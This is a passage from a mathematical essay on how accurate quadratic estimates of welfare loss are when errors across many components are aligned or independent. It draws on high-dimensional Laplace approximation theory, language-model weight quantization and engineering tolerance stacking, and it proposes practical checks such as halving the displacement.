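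root-mean-square cubic term ≤ 0.65 ε³d‖T‖.

When the errors are independent, the quadratic estimate averages ½ε²d, so the typical ratio of the cubic term to the estimate is at most 1.3ε‖T‖, with no factor of √d. If the whole displacement points in the direction where the third derivative is largest, the ratio is ε√d‖T‖/3. In the example with one dangerous direction, ‖T‖ is 0.2, so for 10,000 errors of 0.05 the typical ratio is at most 1.3 per cent in the first case, and the ratio is 33 per cent in the second.

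The earlier bound of (M/6)‖δ‖³ does not show this difference, because it grows as ε³d√d. Katsevich points out that a cubic term can reach that size at some points within the same distance of the optimum. Independent errors rarely land near those points. She also bounds the higher moments of the cubic term, which also grow only in proportion to d, so occasional large values do not restore the extra factor of √d.

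Some welfare functions come close to the limit for independent errors. One example has the cubic term ½k(a·δ)‖δ‖², so that a shift along a raises or lowers the welfare loss from errors in every component. If the errors are independent, this term is typically about kε times the quadratic estimate; if they are aligned, it is kε√d times the estimate. With k = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, the ratios are 0.5 per cent and 50 per cent.

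For other functions, the cubic term is much smaller than the limit. When welfare is a sum of logarithms, the only nonzero entries of T are Tᵢᵢᵢ = −2, so the formula gives 1.3ε³√d. For 10,000 goods with independent errors of 0.05, this is 0.13 per cent of the estimate, compared with 3.3 per cent when all the errors are equal. Katsevich finds that, in a statistical model of category frequencies, the typical size of the cubic term is smaller than the operator-norm bound by a factor of between √d and d.

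These ratios stay small as components are added only if ‖T‖ does not grow with d. For the cubic term (Σδᵢ)³/6, ‖T‖ is d^(3/2). The sum of independent errors is about ε√d, so the typical cubic term is 1.3ε√d times the estimate, a ratio that still grows as √d. For aligned errors, the ratio is much larger, at εd²/3.

### Why the quartic term does not cancel

Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the cubic term. If a displacement δ is as likely as −δ, the cubic term averages to zero and doesn't affect the expected loss. Katsevich uses the same symmetry to show that her cubic correction vanishes for the average of any quantity that is symmetric about the peak.

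The quartic term is the same for δ and −δ, so this symmetry does not remove it. Let Q be the array of fourth derivatives at x*, and let ‖Q‖ be the largest fourth derivative, in absolute value, in any direction of unit length. For independent normal errors, the quartic term averages

(ε⁴/8) Σ Qᵢᵢⱼⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j. It contains d² entries, and if they have the same sign and do not shrink as d grows, the average grows as ε⁴d². Relative to the quadratic estimate, this is of order ε²d.

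The quartic term is at most ‖Q‖‖δ‖⁴/24 in any direction. Aligned and independent errors both have length ‖δ‖ of about ε√d, so in both cases the quartic term is at most about ε²d‖Q‖/12 times the quadratic estimate. Katsevich also bounds the terms beyond the cubic by the fourth power of the length, and obtains d² without a reduction like the one for the cubic term.

The shared limit −½ρ² ln(1 − ‖δ‖²/ρ²) reaches this bound, with ‖Q‖ = 6/ρ². Independence does not make the quadratic estimate more accurate here. With 10,000 independent normal errors of typical size 0.05, the squared length is 25, give or take 0.35. The loss is therefore within about 0.2 of the 14.4 that equal errors cause, and the quartic term alone is 12.5 per cent of the quadratic estimate.

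For a sum of logarithms, the only nonzero entries of Q are Qᵢᵢᵢᵢ = 6, so Σ Qᵢᵢⱼⱼ grows as d rather than d². With independent errors, the quartic term averages 1.5ε² times the quadratic estimate, or 0.375 per cent of it for ε = 0.05. The quartic term exceeds the typical cubic term once there are more than about 1,200 goods, because the cubic term's share of the quadratic estimate falls as 1/√d while the quartic term's share stays the same.

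The two terms can be at most the following fractions of the quadratic estimate, where the aligned errors point in whichever direction makes the term largest.

| Term | Aligned errors | Independent errors, typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | ε√d‖T‖/3 | 1.3ε‖T‖ |
| Quartic | ε²d‖Q‖/12 | ε²d‖Q‖/12 |

Suppose that ‖T‖ and ‖Q‖ are both 1, ε is 0.05, and the planner wants the cubic and quartic terms each to stay below 10 per cent of the estimate. If the errors are aligned, the cubic term can exceed this limit with more than 36 components, long before the quartic term can. If the errors are independent, the cubic term is typically at most 6.5 per cent of the estimate however many components there are, but the quartic term can exceed the limit with more than 480.

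Both thresholds have the form (r/ε)², as in the challenge, with r = 0.3 for aligned errors and r = 1.1 for independent ones. The claim that cubic terms dominate when ε√d is large is therefore right for errors aligned in a sensitive direction. When errors are independent and ‖T‖ does not grow with d, the quartic term is a greater threat to the quadratic estimate than the cubic term, and a planner who checks only for skewness in the loss will miss it.

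## The same approximation in Bayesian statistics and in neural network weights

Bayesian statisticians often replace a function of many variables with its quadratic expansion around the optimum, and they have proved theorems about how much data this approximation needs to be accurate as the number of variables grows. Engineers who compress neural networks use the same expansion to predict the damage from rounding billions of weights at once, but their evidence for its accuracy comes from a small number of measurements.

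### The Laplace approximation

A posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown quantity, given the data. Suppose buses arrive at an unknown rate of x per hour, and n recorded waiting times average one hour. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution and all rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the posterior density at x is proportional to xⁿe^(−nx), which equals e^(−n(x − ln x)). With x = 1 + δ, the exponent is a constant minus n times the loss in the running example, δ − ln(1 + δ).

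The Laplace approximation replaces that loss with ½δ². The density is then proportional to e^(−nδ²/2), which makes it a normal distribution centred on the most probable rate, x = 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 waiting times. Statisticians use the approximation because a normal distribution has simple formulas, while exact answers require integrating over every unknown, which is slow when there are many unknowns. *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) traces its use in Bayesian statistics to a 1986 paper by Tierney and Kadane.

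The posterior density of a vector θ of d unknowns is proportional to e^(−nf(θ)). The function f corresponds to the welfare loss, its minimiser θ̂ corresponds to x*, and H is the Hessian of f at θ̂. In coordinates where H is the identity matrix, each unknown typically lies about 1/√n from its most probable value, so 1/√n corresponds to the per-component error ε. The whole vector typically lies about √(d/n) from θ̂, which corresponds to ε√d.

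### A condition on curvature and a bound on the error

Katsevich measures the approximation's error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. At a distance of 0.05, no probability is wrong by more than five percentage points.

Her theorem assumes that f is convex, with continuous second derivatives and a single minimiser. Choose a number r of at least 6, and consider every θ whose distance from θ̂ is at most r√(d/n) in the local norm. Let δ₃ be the largest ratio, within this neighbourhood, of the change in the Hessian since θ̂ to the distance from θ̂, both in units set by H. (The symbol has nothing to do with the displacement δ.) If the neighbourhood contains only permitted values and

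rδ₃√(d/n) ≤ ½,

then

total variation distance ≤ δ₃d/√(2n) + 3e^(−dr²/9).

The last term allows for the probability outside the neighbourhood.

With d = 100, δ₃ = 1 and r = 6, the condition becomes 60/√n ≤ ½, which requires at least 14,400 observations. The last term is 3e^(−400), which is negligible. But with 14,400 observations the main term is 0.59, a weak guarantee for a distance that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 2,000,000 observations.

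The numbers differ so much because the condition limits how much the curvature changes, while the bound limits an absolute error. With 14,400 observations, the typical distance √(d/n) is 1/12. The curvature changes by at most a twelfth over that distance, so the quadratic estimate of f is off by at most a third of a twelfth, or 2.8 per cent. Most planners would accept such an error in a welfare loss. But the posterior density depends on e^(−nf), and nf is about d/2 = 50 at that distance. A 2.8 per cent error in nf is then 1.4, which is enough to make the density wrong by a factor of four.

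As d grows, so does nf, and an error that is a fixed percentage of nf grows in absolute terms. With δ₃ = 1 and r = 6, meeting the condition on curvature requires 144d observations, while an error bound of 0.05 requires 200d². For 10,000 unknowns, that is 1.44 million observations for the curvature condition and 20 billion for the error bound.

### From d³ to d²

For a long time, proofs that a posterior with many unknowns is close to normal required n to be much larger than d³. According to Katsevich, researchers thought this condition was necessary. One reason to doubt it was that, outside Bayesian statistics, best-fitting parameter values were known to follow a normal distribution in some models when n was only much larger than d².

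The powers d³ and d² correspond to aligned and independent errors, respectively. At a distance of √(d/n) in the worst direction, n times the cubic term of f can be as large as δ₃√(d³/n)/6, which is small only if n is much larger than d³. But a posterior spreads in all directions, and n times the typical cubic term is at most about 0.65δ₃d/√n, which is small once n is much larger than d². Katsevich and Spokoiny credit Kasprzak and colleagues and Katsevich's earlier work with bounds that achieve the lower power, d².

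The proof of the theorem above compares slopes instead of values. A log-Sobolev inequality limits the total variation distance, within the neighbourhood, to √(n/2) times the root-mean-square gap between the slope of f and the slope of its quadratic approximation. That gap is at most about δ₃d/n, so the product is at most about δ₃d/√(2n), which is the main term of the bound.

The power of d cannot be lowered further in general. Katsevich shows that the total variation distance is half the average absolute value of n times the cubic term, plus or minus a remainder of order d²/n. For an idealised version of logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, she proves that the cubic part is at least a fixed multiple of d/√n. When d/√n is small, the remainder is too small to cancel the cubic part. So if n is a large fixed multiple of d², the error stays above some positive level however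 large d becomes.

### What the model contributes

The number of observations required, n, depends not only on the number of unknowns, d, but also on the factor δ₃, which may itself vary with d. In logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, Katsevich finds that δ₃ stays below a constant with high probability, so n much larger than d² is enough. When the unknowns are the frequencies of d + 1 categories, δ₃ is 1/√p, where p is the smallest frequency. This is at least √d, so the bound requires n to be much larger than d³. For the function ½‖θ‖² + |Σθᵢ|³/6, δ₃ is d^(3/2), and the bound requires n to be much larger than d⁵. With 100 unknowns, an error bound of 0.05 would then require two trillion observations.

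*Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) makes the same point about the true requirement, as opposed to the requirement of a particular bound. It describes a model in which n apparently must exceed d³, although nobody has proved this.

Other models need far less data than the general theorem suggests. If the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the data given θ) is quadratic, the main source of error vanishes. In linear regression with normal noise, for example, it can be enough for n to be much larger than d.

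The approximation also works well for separable functions. Suppose there are d = 100 unrelated bus routes, each with its own unknown rate and n waiting times that average one hour. The cubic terms of the routes are independent and partly cancel, so n times their sum is typically 1.3√(d/n). To leading order, the total variation distance is about half of √(d/n), which falls to 0.05 with about 10,000 waiting times per route. The general theorem, with δ₃ slightly above 2, would require more than 8 million.

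Katsevich and Spokoiny replace the number of unknowns, d, in the bound with an effective dimension, which can be anywhere from 1 to d depending on how one measures distance. A different distance measure may reduce the effective dimension but increase the factor for changing curvature, so they look for the best compromise.

Their main example is reconstructing a signal from smoothed and noisy measurements, as in some medical scans. The signal is a sum of waves, and the unknowns are their sizes. Smoothing removes most of the information about fine detail, so the data give the kth unknown a curvature of only about n/k^(2β), where β describes the strength of the smoothing. The prior, which expresses what the statistician believed before seeing the data, adds a curvature of k^(2γ). The prior is a normal distribution, so its logarithm is exactly quadratic and its third derivative is zero.

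With β = γ = 1 and n = 100 million, the data outweigh the prior for only about the first 100 unknowns. If we measure distance by the curvature that the data provide, the effective dimension is about 110, whether the model has a thousand unknowns or a million. Under mild assumptions about β and γ, Katsevich and Spokoiny's best bound does not depend on the number of unknowns. Welfare could behave similarly if errors in most components caused large, exactly quadratic losses and only a few components had curvature that changed.

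### Correcting for the cubic term

Since the cubic term causes the leading error, Katsevich restores that term by multiplying the normal density by 1 + S, where S is minus n times the cubic term.

In the example with one bus route, S is nδ³/3. With 100 waiting times, the Laplace approximation gives a 50 per cent chance that the true rate is below one bus per hour. The exact posterior and the corrected approximation both give 47.34 per cent. The mean is 1 under the Laplace approximation and exactly 1.01 under the other two.

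With d unknowns and n observations, the correction reduces the total variation error from order d/√n to order (d/√n)², and the error in the mean from order d/√n to order (d/√n)³. These orders ignore factors that depend on the model. For 100 unknowns and 2,000,000 observations, d/√n is 0.07, its square is 0.005 and its cube is 0.0004. Katsevich describes the correction as the first proved to improve the approximation by an order of magnitude in high dimensions.

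The correction vanishes for events that are symmetric around θ̂, so for these the plain approximation is already accurate to order d²/n. The corrected density can become negative far from θ̂. This is harmless when computing an average, but one can't draw random samples directly from a density that is negative in places.

### When the quartic term dominates

Statisticians also need the total area under e^(−nf), which they use to compare models. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, study this integral when n is much larger than d but not necessarily larger than d². One of their examples is

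f(θ) = ½‖θ‖² + ‖θ‖⁴/24.

Suppose there are d = 10,000 unknowns and n = 1,000,000 observations, so that n is a hundredth of d². The squared distance ‖θ‖² is typically d/n = 0.01, and the quartic term is a twelfth of 0.01, or 0.083 per cent, of the quadratic term. Since nf is about 5,000, the quartic term adds about 4.2 to it. The true integral is therefore about 1/64 of the Laplace estimate, even though the quadratic estimate of f is accurate to better than one part in a thousand.

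An earlier method adds correction terms to the Laplace estimate of the integral. After the first correction, the ratio of the corrected estimate to the Laplace estimate is 1 − 4.17 = −3.17, which is impossible because the integral of a positive function cannot be negative. Katsevich and Katsevich instead expand the logarithm of the integral. Their first correction to the logarithm is −d²/(24n) − d/(12n), which gives a ratio of e^(−4.17), or 0.0155, compared with the true ratio of 0.0156.

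Each further correction term lets the method work for larger d relative to n. After one correction, the remaining error in the logarithm is of order d³/n², and after two it is of order d⁴/n³. With enough terms, n needs to grow only slightly faster than d. If n grows more slowly than that, the posterior no longer concentrates near θ̂, and we cannot expect derivatives at θ̂ to describe it. These results assume that the higher derivatives of f, measured in the direction where they are largest, do not grow with d.

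### Where the comparison with welfare stops

The requirement that n be much larger than d² is too strict for estimating welfare loss. With ε = 1/√n, it would require ε to be well below 1/d, or 0.0001 for 10,000 components. A planner who wants the estimated loss to be within 10 per cent of the true loss needs only a small relative error. If δ₃ doesn't grow with d, keeping ε√d small is enough, and that allows errors approaching 0.01. In the example with the quartic term, the planner's estimate would be off by less than 0.1 per cent.

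The statistician's stricter standard does apply if the loss enters an exponential, as it does for the firm in the O-ring example, which needs exp(½‖δ‖²) attempts to deliver one sound product. If the firm's true loss in logarithms were 4.2 above the estimate, it would need about 64 times as many attempts as it expected.

The comparison can also be too favourable to the planner. In the Laplace approximation, the curvature determines how far θ spreads in each direction, and the errors are independent after rescaling by H. A planner's errors may instead line up in the direction where curvature changes fastest. A statistician can also reduce 1/√n by collecting more data, while a planner with a biased forecast may repeat the same errors every year.

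### Rounding the weights of a language model

A large language model contains billions of numbers called weights. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values. With 4 bits per weight there are 16 possible values, and with 2 bits there are only 4.

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, predict how much this raises a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. A model consists of layers, each with its own table of weights. Let tₗ be the root-mean-square rounding error in layer l, divided by the root-mean-square size of the layer's weights. If these relative errors are small enough, then on average

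perplexity after rounding ≈ perplexity before + Σαₗtₗ²,

where αₗ depends on the layer but not on the method of rounding. This is the quadratic estimate with a simplified Hessian, which has the same curvature in every direction within a layer and no interactions between layers. The theorem assumes that perplexity is smooth near the original weights and that those weights are a local minimum of it.

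The relative error tₗ does not grow with the number of weights. Malinovskii and colleagues first rotate the weights so that they are approximately normally distributed. For such weights, the best grid of single values gives a relative error of about 10 per cent at 4 bits, 19 per cent at 3 bits and 34 per cent at 2 bits. The predicted rise in perplexity is therefore about 3.6 times as large at 3 bits as at 4, for a layer of any size.

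They compared predicted with measured perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with its weights rounded to 2 to 8 bits. They report that the theorem predicts the effect of rounding "remarkably well" from 3 to 8 bits, which leaves out 2 bits. The quadratic estimate still worked when the errors reached a fifth of the size of the weights, which suggests that a large number of components is not enough to ruin it.

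*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from a different test. It compares the actual change in a model's loss with estimates from the first and second derivatives at the original weights, and finds the estimates inaccurate when the weights are fully rounded. It attributes this to the number of weights, since billions of small errors add up to a displacement too large for the Taylor expansion to be accurate. As evidence, it shows that the second-order estimate improves as the rounded weights move back in a straight line towards the original ones.

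This test can't show that the number of weights causes the inaccuracy, because moving back along the line shrinks every individual error as well as the total. A separable loss with large errors in each component would give the same result. Rounding a random subset of the weights would be more informative. If the estimate is equally inaccurate when only one weight in a hundred is rounded, the individual errors are too large. If it becomes accurate, the accumulation of errors is the more likely cause.

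Both papers may be right, because a loss can grow with the square of the distance from the starting point but with a coefficient other than half the curvature there. This would happen if the curvature fluctuated over distances much shorter than a rounding error. A formula with the right coefficient for each layer would then predict the loss well, while one based on the Hessian at the original weights would not. Neither paper tests this explanation.

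A simpler difficulty is that the original weights may not be an optimum. In the line test, the linear term alone is quite accurate when the displacement is reduced to a hundredth of its full length, so the slope at the starting point is not zero. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) notes that existing rounding methods assume the slope is about zero and keep only the quadratic term. *VisionMX* (2026), a study of image models, warns that training does not guarantee a slope near zero, and that large rounding errors or kinks in the network's functions can also invalidate the estimate. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that unbiased random rounding can remove the linear term on average.

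Engineers also have to approximate the Hessian, which has too many entries to compute for a large model. *BARQ* (2026) therefore splits the bound on the estimate's error into a part from the slope, a part from approximating the Hessian, and a cubic part of at most a constant times ‖δ‖³. Small rounding errors keep the cubic part small, but the other two parts can remain.

Even with an exact Hessian, minimising the quadratic estimate can lead to a bad choice of rounding. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) constructs an example with only two weights, in which the loss has a low-loss valley with no curvature across its floor. The quadratic estimate therefore assigns no loss to movement across the valley. The rounding that minimises the estimate puts the weights outside the valley, although another available rounding would have kept them inside, and the extra loss grows in proportion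 to the valley's sharpness.

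## The precision each component needs

The largest error each component can have before the quadratic estimate becomes unreliable depends on the form of the welfare function and the pattern of the errors. The table gives this tolerance, ε, for d = 10,000 components, each with curvature 1 at the optimum, and a planner who wants the estimate to be within η = 10 per cent. The last column gives the quadratic estimate of the loss, ½ε²d, when every component has an error of ε.

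| Welfare function | Error pattern | Tolerance for ε | Value | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | All the same sign | 3η/2 | 0.15 | 112.5 |
| Shared limit, ρ = 10 | Any signs | ρ√(2η/d) | 0.045 | 10 |
| One dangerous direction, ρ = 10 | Aligned with it | 1.5ρη/√d | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| Fixed limit S = 500 on the sum of the errors | All the same sign | well below S/d | well below 0.05 | well below 12.5 |
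| Unknown, with m = 1 and M = 0.1 | Any | 3mη/(M√d) | 0.03 | 4.5 |

The formulas for the logarithms, the shared limit and the dangerous direction keep only the first term of the Taylor expansion after the quadratic one, so at the values in the table the true loss can differ from the estimate by slightly more than 10 per cent. It is 12 per cent above the estimate for the shared limit, and 11 per cent above it for logarithms when every good is 0.15 below its best amount. Cutting the tolerances by a tenth reduces the error to about 10 per cent or less.

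The formula for unknown structure is the ball bound, which holds for any welfare function with those values of m and M. *BARQ* derives the cubic limit behind it from a weaker condition than a cap on changes in the whole Hessian. M has to bound only the third derivative in the direction of the displacement, at points on the straight line from x* to the outcome. In the example with one dangerous direction, this derivative at x* is 0.2 along that direction but about 0.0000002 along a typical displacement from independent errors. A planner who knows the pattern of the errors can therefore often use a much smaller M.

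Only the tolerance for the sum of logarithms stays the same as components are added. For that sum, the estimate fails when individual components are rounded too coarsely. Similarly, *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) uses a second-order approximation for rounding the weights of language models and predicts that it will be less accurate when each weight has very few bits. Each additional bit halves the rounding error, so tightening the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.015 takes 3.3 more bits per component.

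When the limit on the sum is fixed, ε must stay below S/d by a margin that depends on how the loss rises as the reserve runs out. If the loss follows the same logarithmic form as in the dangerous direction, S/√d = 5 replaces ρ, and the tolerance is 0.15S/d, or 0.0075.

Engineers face the same constraint when many parts have to fit together. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995) reviews their methods for Boeing. For n parts and a total limit of Q, each part's tolerance is again Q/n in the worst case and Q/√n if the errors are independent. If the errors are also normal and each tolerance covers three standard deviations, only 0.27 per cent of assemblies exceed Q under the Q/√n rule. For 16 parts and a Q of 0.004 inches, the tolerance is 0.00025 inches in the worst case and 0.001 inches for independent errors.

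Scholz warns that parts may share errors if they come from the same process or expand together in heat. He also notes that assemblies have failed more often in practice than the formula for independent errors predicts. One compromise adds up the shifts in each part's average size as if they all went in the same direction, and treats only the remaining variation as independent. With 10,000 parts of tolerance T, shifts that use up 1 per cent of each tolerance contribute 100T and the remaining variation contributes 99T. The total is about twice the 100T that independent errors alone would give.

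### Accurate estimates and tolerable losses

The planner also needs the loss itself to be acceptable. If τ is the largest tolerable loss, the condition ½hε²d ≤ τ gives

ε ≤ √(2τ/(hd)).

This is the stricter requirement whenever τ is below the estimated loss in the last column of the table.

Suppose τ is 10, which is a thousandth of total welfare if each of the 10,000 components contributes 1. The loss requirement then allows errors of up to 0.045. For the sum of logarithms, this is stricter than the accuracy requirement, which allows 0.15. For the shared limit, both requirements allow 0.045. The accuracy requirement is stricter in the other cases, allowing 0.015 for the dangerous direction, 0.0075 for the fixed limit in its logarithmic form, and 0.03 for unknown structure. If τ is 1, the loss requirement allows 0.014 and is the stricter one in every case except the fixed limit.

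The planner has to check both requirements because an inaccurate estimate can make an intolerable loss look acceptable. With the shared limit and τ = 20, the formula allows errors of 0.063, but errors of that size cause a true loss of 25.5. The largest error that keeps the true loss within 20 is 0.057. If the loss instead flattens out with distance, the estimate is too high, so keeping the estimate below τ also keeps the true loss below τ, even when the estimate is badly wrong.

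If τ stays fixed as components are added, the loss requirement tightens as 1/√d. The accuracy requirement tightens at the same rate for both the shared limit and the dangerous direction, so whichever requirement is stricter stays stricter. If τ grows in proportion to d, the loss requirement doesn't tighten. With a million components and a τ of 1,000, it allows errors of 0.045, while the accuracy requirement allows 0.0045 for the shared limit and 0.0015 for the dangerous direction.

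### Halving the displacement

A planner who doesn't know the third derivatives may still have a model that can calculate welfare for any outcome. The planner doesn't know the actual errors, or they would have corrected them, but can simulate errors of the expected size and pattern, calculate the loss, and then calculate it again with every error halved. If the loss is quadratic, the first loss will be four times the second.

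For 10,000 errors of 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Welfare function and errors | Loss at δ | Loss at δ/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly quadratic | 12.50 | 3.125 | 4.00 |
| Sum of logarithms, all upwards | 12.10 | 3.074 | 3.94 |
| Shared limit | 14.38 | 3.227 | 4.46 |
| Dangerous direction, all upwards | 19.31 | 3.768 | 5.13 |
| Dangerous direction, independent | 12.50 | 3.125 | 4.00 |

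The planner can also use the ratio to gauge the size of the estimate's error. If the cubic and quartic terms are small fractions k and p of the quadratic term, halving δ reduces these fractions to k/2 and p/4, so the ratio is about 4(1 + k/2 + 3p/4). To distinguish the two terms, the planner can reverse the sign of every error. For the sum of logarithms, the ratio then moves from 3.94 to 4.07, crossing 4, which suggests a cubic term. For the shared limit, it stays at 4.46, which suggests a quartic term. That is 11.4 per cent above 4, so p is about four thirds of 11.4 per cent, or 15 per cent, which matches the actual gap between the loss and the estimate.

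A ratio close to 2 means the loss is roughly proportional to the displacement. The starting point may not be an optimum, or welfare may have a kink there. Scholz's example of a kink is the distance of a drilled hole's centre from its intended position, √(x² + y²), which has no derivative at zero. He found that such functions occur in practice but receive little recognition in the literature.

Programmers use a similar test to check derivatives. The manual for dolfin-adjoint, a software library for optimising physical simulations, tells users to halve the step repeatedly and check that the error of the linear approximation falls by a factor of 4 each time. They need the factor of 4 only for small steps, because they are checking whether the gradient is correct. A planner has to start with full-size errors, because any smooth loss with positive curvature gives a ratio near 4 if the displacement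 is short enough.

We can apply the halving test to results in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*. Moving a language model's weights a tenth of the way towards their rounded values raised its loss by 0.00100, and moving them a twentieth of the way raised it by 0.000273. The ratio is 3.7 rather than 4 because the slope at the original weights isn't zero. Subtracting the linear term, which is 0.0000892 at the first point and half that at the second, gives a ratio of 3.99, so the rest of the increase is almost exactly quadratic over this range. Extending the same linear and quadratic terms to the fully rounded weights gives a predicted rise of 0.092, close to the measured 0.100.

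The paper's own second-order term was −0.00006. The ratios suggest that the fault lies in the paper's approximation to the Hessian, rather than in the Taylor expansion's small range of validity, which is the paper's explanation. The approximation multiplies slopes together and negates the result, so the second-order term can never be positive, although the loss clearly curves upwards.

The halving test can also miss an error. The loss with a ripple, ½δ² + 0.00005(100δ − sin 100δ), is 28 per cent above its quadratic estimate at δ = 0.0428, yet its halving ratio there is 4.00. A second halving reveals the error by giving a ratio of 4.39.

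### Sampling curvature along the path

The loss is a weighted average of the curvature between x* and the outcome, so the planner can also measure that curvature at a few points. Let κ(t) be δᵀ∇²L(tδ)δ, the curvature at a fraction t of the way. For a small step s,

κ(t) ≈ [L((t + s)δ) − 2L(tδ) + L((t − s)δ)]/s²,

which requires only three values of the loss. Simpson's rule, a standard method for approximating integrals, then gives

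L(δ) ≈ [κ(0) + 2κ(½)]/6.

This formula gives no weight to the curvature at the end of the path. For the shared limit with 10,000 errors of 0.05, κ is 25 at the start and 30.2 halfway, so the formula gives a loss of 14.2, close to the true 14.4. The ripple at δ = 0.0428 also shows up in the formula, which gives a loss 28 per cent above the estimate there.

*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* samples slopes instead of curvatures. Its method predicts a rise of 0.1042 with the path divided into 4 intervals and 0.1026 with 32. The actual rise was 0.1024.

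Sampling misses whatever happens between the sampled points. At δ = 0.0628, the ripple's curvature is exactly 1 both at the start and halfway, so the formula finds no error, although the true loss is 16 per cent above the estimate. (The halving test does detect this, with a ratio of 3.52.)

For welfare functions with an explicit formula, some methods bound the loss at every point in an interval. The classical method, reviewed in *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023), uses the lowest and highest values of the second derivative in the interval. For δ − ln(1 + δ) within 0.15 of the optimum, these are 0.76 and 1.38, so the loss must lie between 0.38δ² and 0.69δ². The tightest possible bounds are 0.455δ² and 0.556δ². According to the same paper, calculating a derivative's range by plain interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder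 Series* (2022) presents AutoBound, an algorithm that often computes tighter bounds and works for functions of many variables.

### Random errors, shared directions and cliffs

Each of these tests follows one displacement, so the planner has to choose which ones to try, and could draw them at random. JCGM (2008), an international committee that writes guides for measurement laboratories, recommends this for any uncertainty calculation in which the Taylor approximation is in doubt. The laboratory draws all the inputs from their assumed distributions, recalculates the result each time, and compares the range of results with the range the approximation predicts. If the two agree within a stated tolerance, the committee considers the approximation valid for that case and for sufficiently similar ones. In one of its examples, the calibration of a mass standard, the approximation passes only when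 it includes higher-order terms.

JCGM suggests at least 200,000 draws to estimate a range that should contain 95 per cent of results. For a slow model, it accepts 50 or 100 draws, though the results are less reliable. A hundred draws have a 95 per cent chance of missing a disaster that occurs on average once in 2,000 draws.

Errors that the planner draws independently largely cancel along any shared direction, so even a very large number of draws will rarely produce a large combined error along one. With 10,000 errors of 0.05, the best of a thousand draws would typically reach less than 0.2 along a dangerous direction whose limit is at 10. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for image classifiers. Random noise generally has to be about √d times as long as the most damaging perturbation to change the classifier's answer. If an adversary can choose the noise within a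 random subspace of dimension m, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1 per cent of d.

The same limitation affects software tests of derivatives. tlm_adjoint's *Verifying derivative calculations* explains that its test checks a single direction, by default a pseudorandom one, and that users can repeat it with another. A planner should therefore list the inputs that many components share, such as a price forecast or an exchange rate, and test each one separately by moving every component that depends on it. Each input should be tested both upwards and downwards, because the results can differ. In the dangerous direction, the halving ratio for errors of 0.05 is 5.13 upwards and 3.52 downwards. These tests still miss any shared input that the planner has not thought of.

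The planner can also check for interactions without knowing their source, by moving one group of components at a time, adding up the losses, and comparing the sum with the loss from moving all the groups together. With the shared limit and 100 groups of 100 components, the separate losses add up to 12.52, while the combined loss is 14.38. For the 16 layers of the language model in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, the separate losses add up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 for all layers together. The Hessian can contain interactions too, so a gap does not prove that the quadratic estimate is wrong. To find out whether it is, the planner can combine this test with the halving test.

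None of these tests can detect a sudden drop in welfare just beyond the tested displacement. Suppose the loss is exactly ½‖δ‖² until net overspending uses up a reserve of 500. The government then stops work, and welfare falls by a further 1,000. If 10,000 lines are each 0.049 over budget, overspending is 490. The halving ratio is exactly 4, the curvature is constant along the whole path, and the estimate is exact. At 0.051 per line, overspending is 510, the estimate is 13, and the true loss is 1,013.

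Testing errors two or three times as large as expected would reveal this cliff. The planner can also list known hard limits, such as reserves, capacities and legal thresholds, and calculate how close the expected errors come to each. Testing within the welfare model will not find a limit that the model leaves out.

### Precision on shared directions

Improving one shared input can reduce the loss more than the same effort spread across all the components. For example, suppose a budget has 10,000 lines and its welfare function has one dangerous direction, with ρ = 10. Every line relies on the same inflation forecast, whose error typically moves them all by 0.03 in the same direction. Each line also has an independent error of 0.04, which brings the typical error per line to 0.05. The independent errors contribute ½ × 0.04² × 10,000 = 8 to the quadratic estimate. The forecast error moves the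 outcome by 0.03 × 100 = 3 in the dangerous direction and contributes 4.5.

The planner has 10,000 hours for further research. Each hour produces one more independent estimate, as good as the original, of either a line's own needs or the inflation rate. Averaging the original estimate with n new ones divides the mean squared error by n + 1. Research on the lines uses the existing inflation forecast, so it does not correct that forecast.

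| Use of the hours | Loss from lines' own errors | Loss from the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 4.50 | 12.50 |
| One hour on every line | 4.00 | 4.50 | 8.50 |
| One hour on each of 9,900 lines, 100 hours on the forecast | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.08 |

Moving 1 per cent of the hours to the forecast more than halves the remaining loss and makes the estimate more accurate. If the forecast error is upwards and of typical size, the true loss is 9 per cent above the estimate before any research and 14 per cent above it after an hour on every line, because that research reduces only the part of the loss that is exactly quadratic. With 100 hours on the forecast, the gap almost disappears.

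This advantage depends on the research for every line using the same old forecast. If the research instead measured each line's total error independently, including the part due to inflation, averaging the 10,000 measurements would also reveal the forecast error, and equal effort on every line would be enough to correct it.

*The Complexity of Economic Decisions* (Gabaix and Graeber, 2024) models how people divide limited attention in similar problems. In the model, people put more effort into the factors that account for most of the variation in the best choice. A decision becomes easier as one factor comes to dominate, even if the number of factors stays the same.

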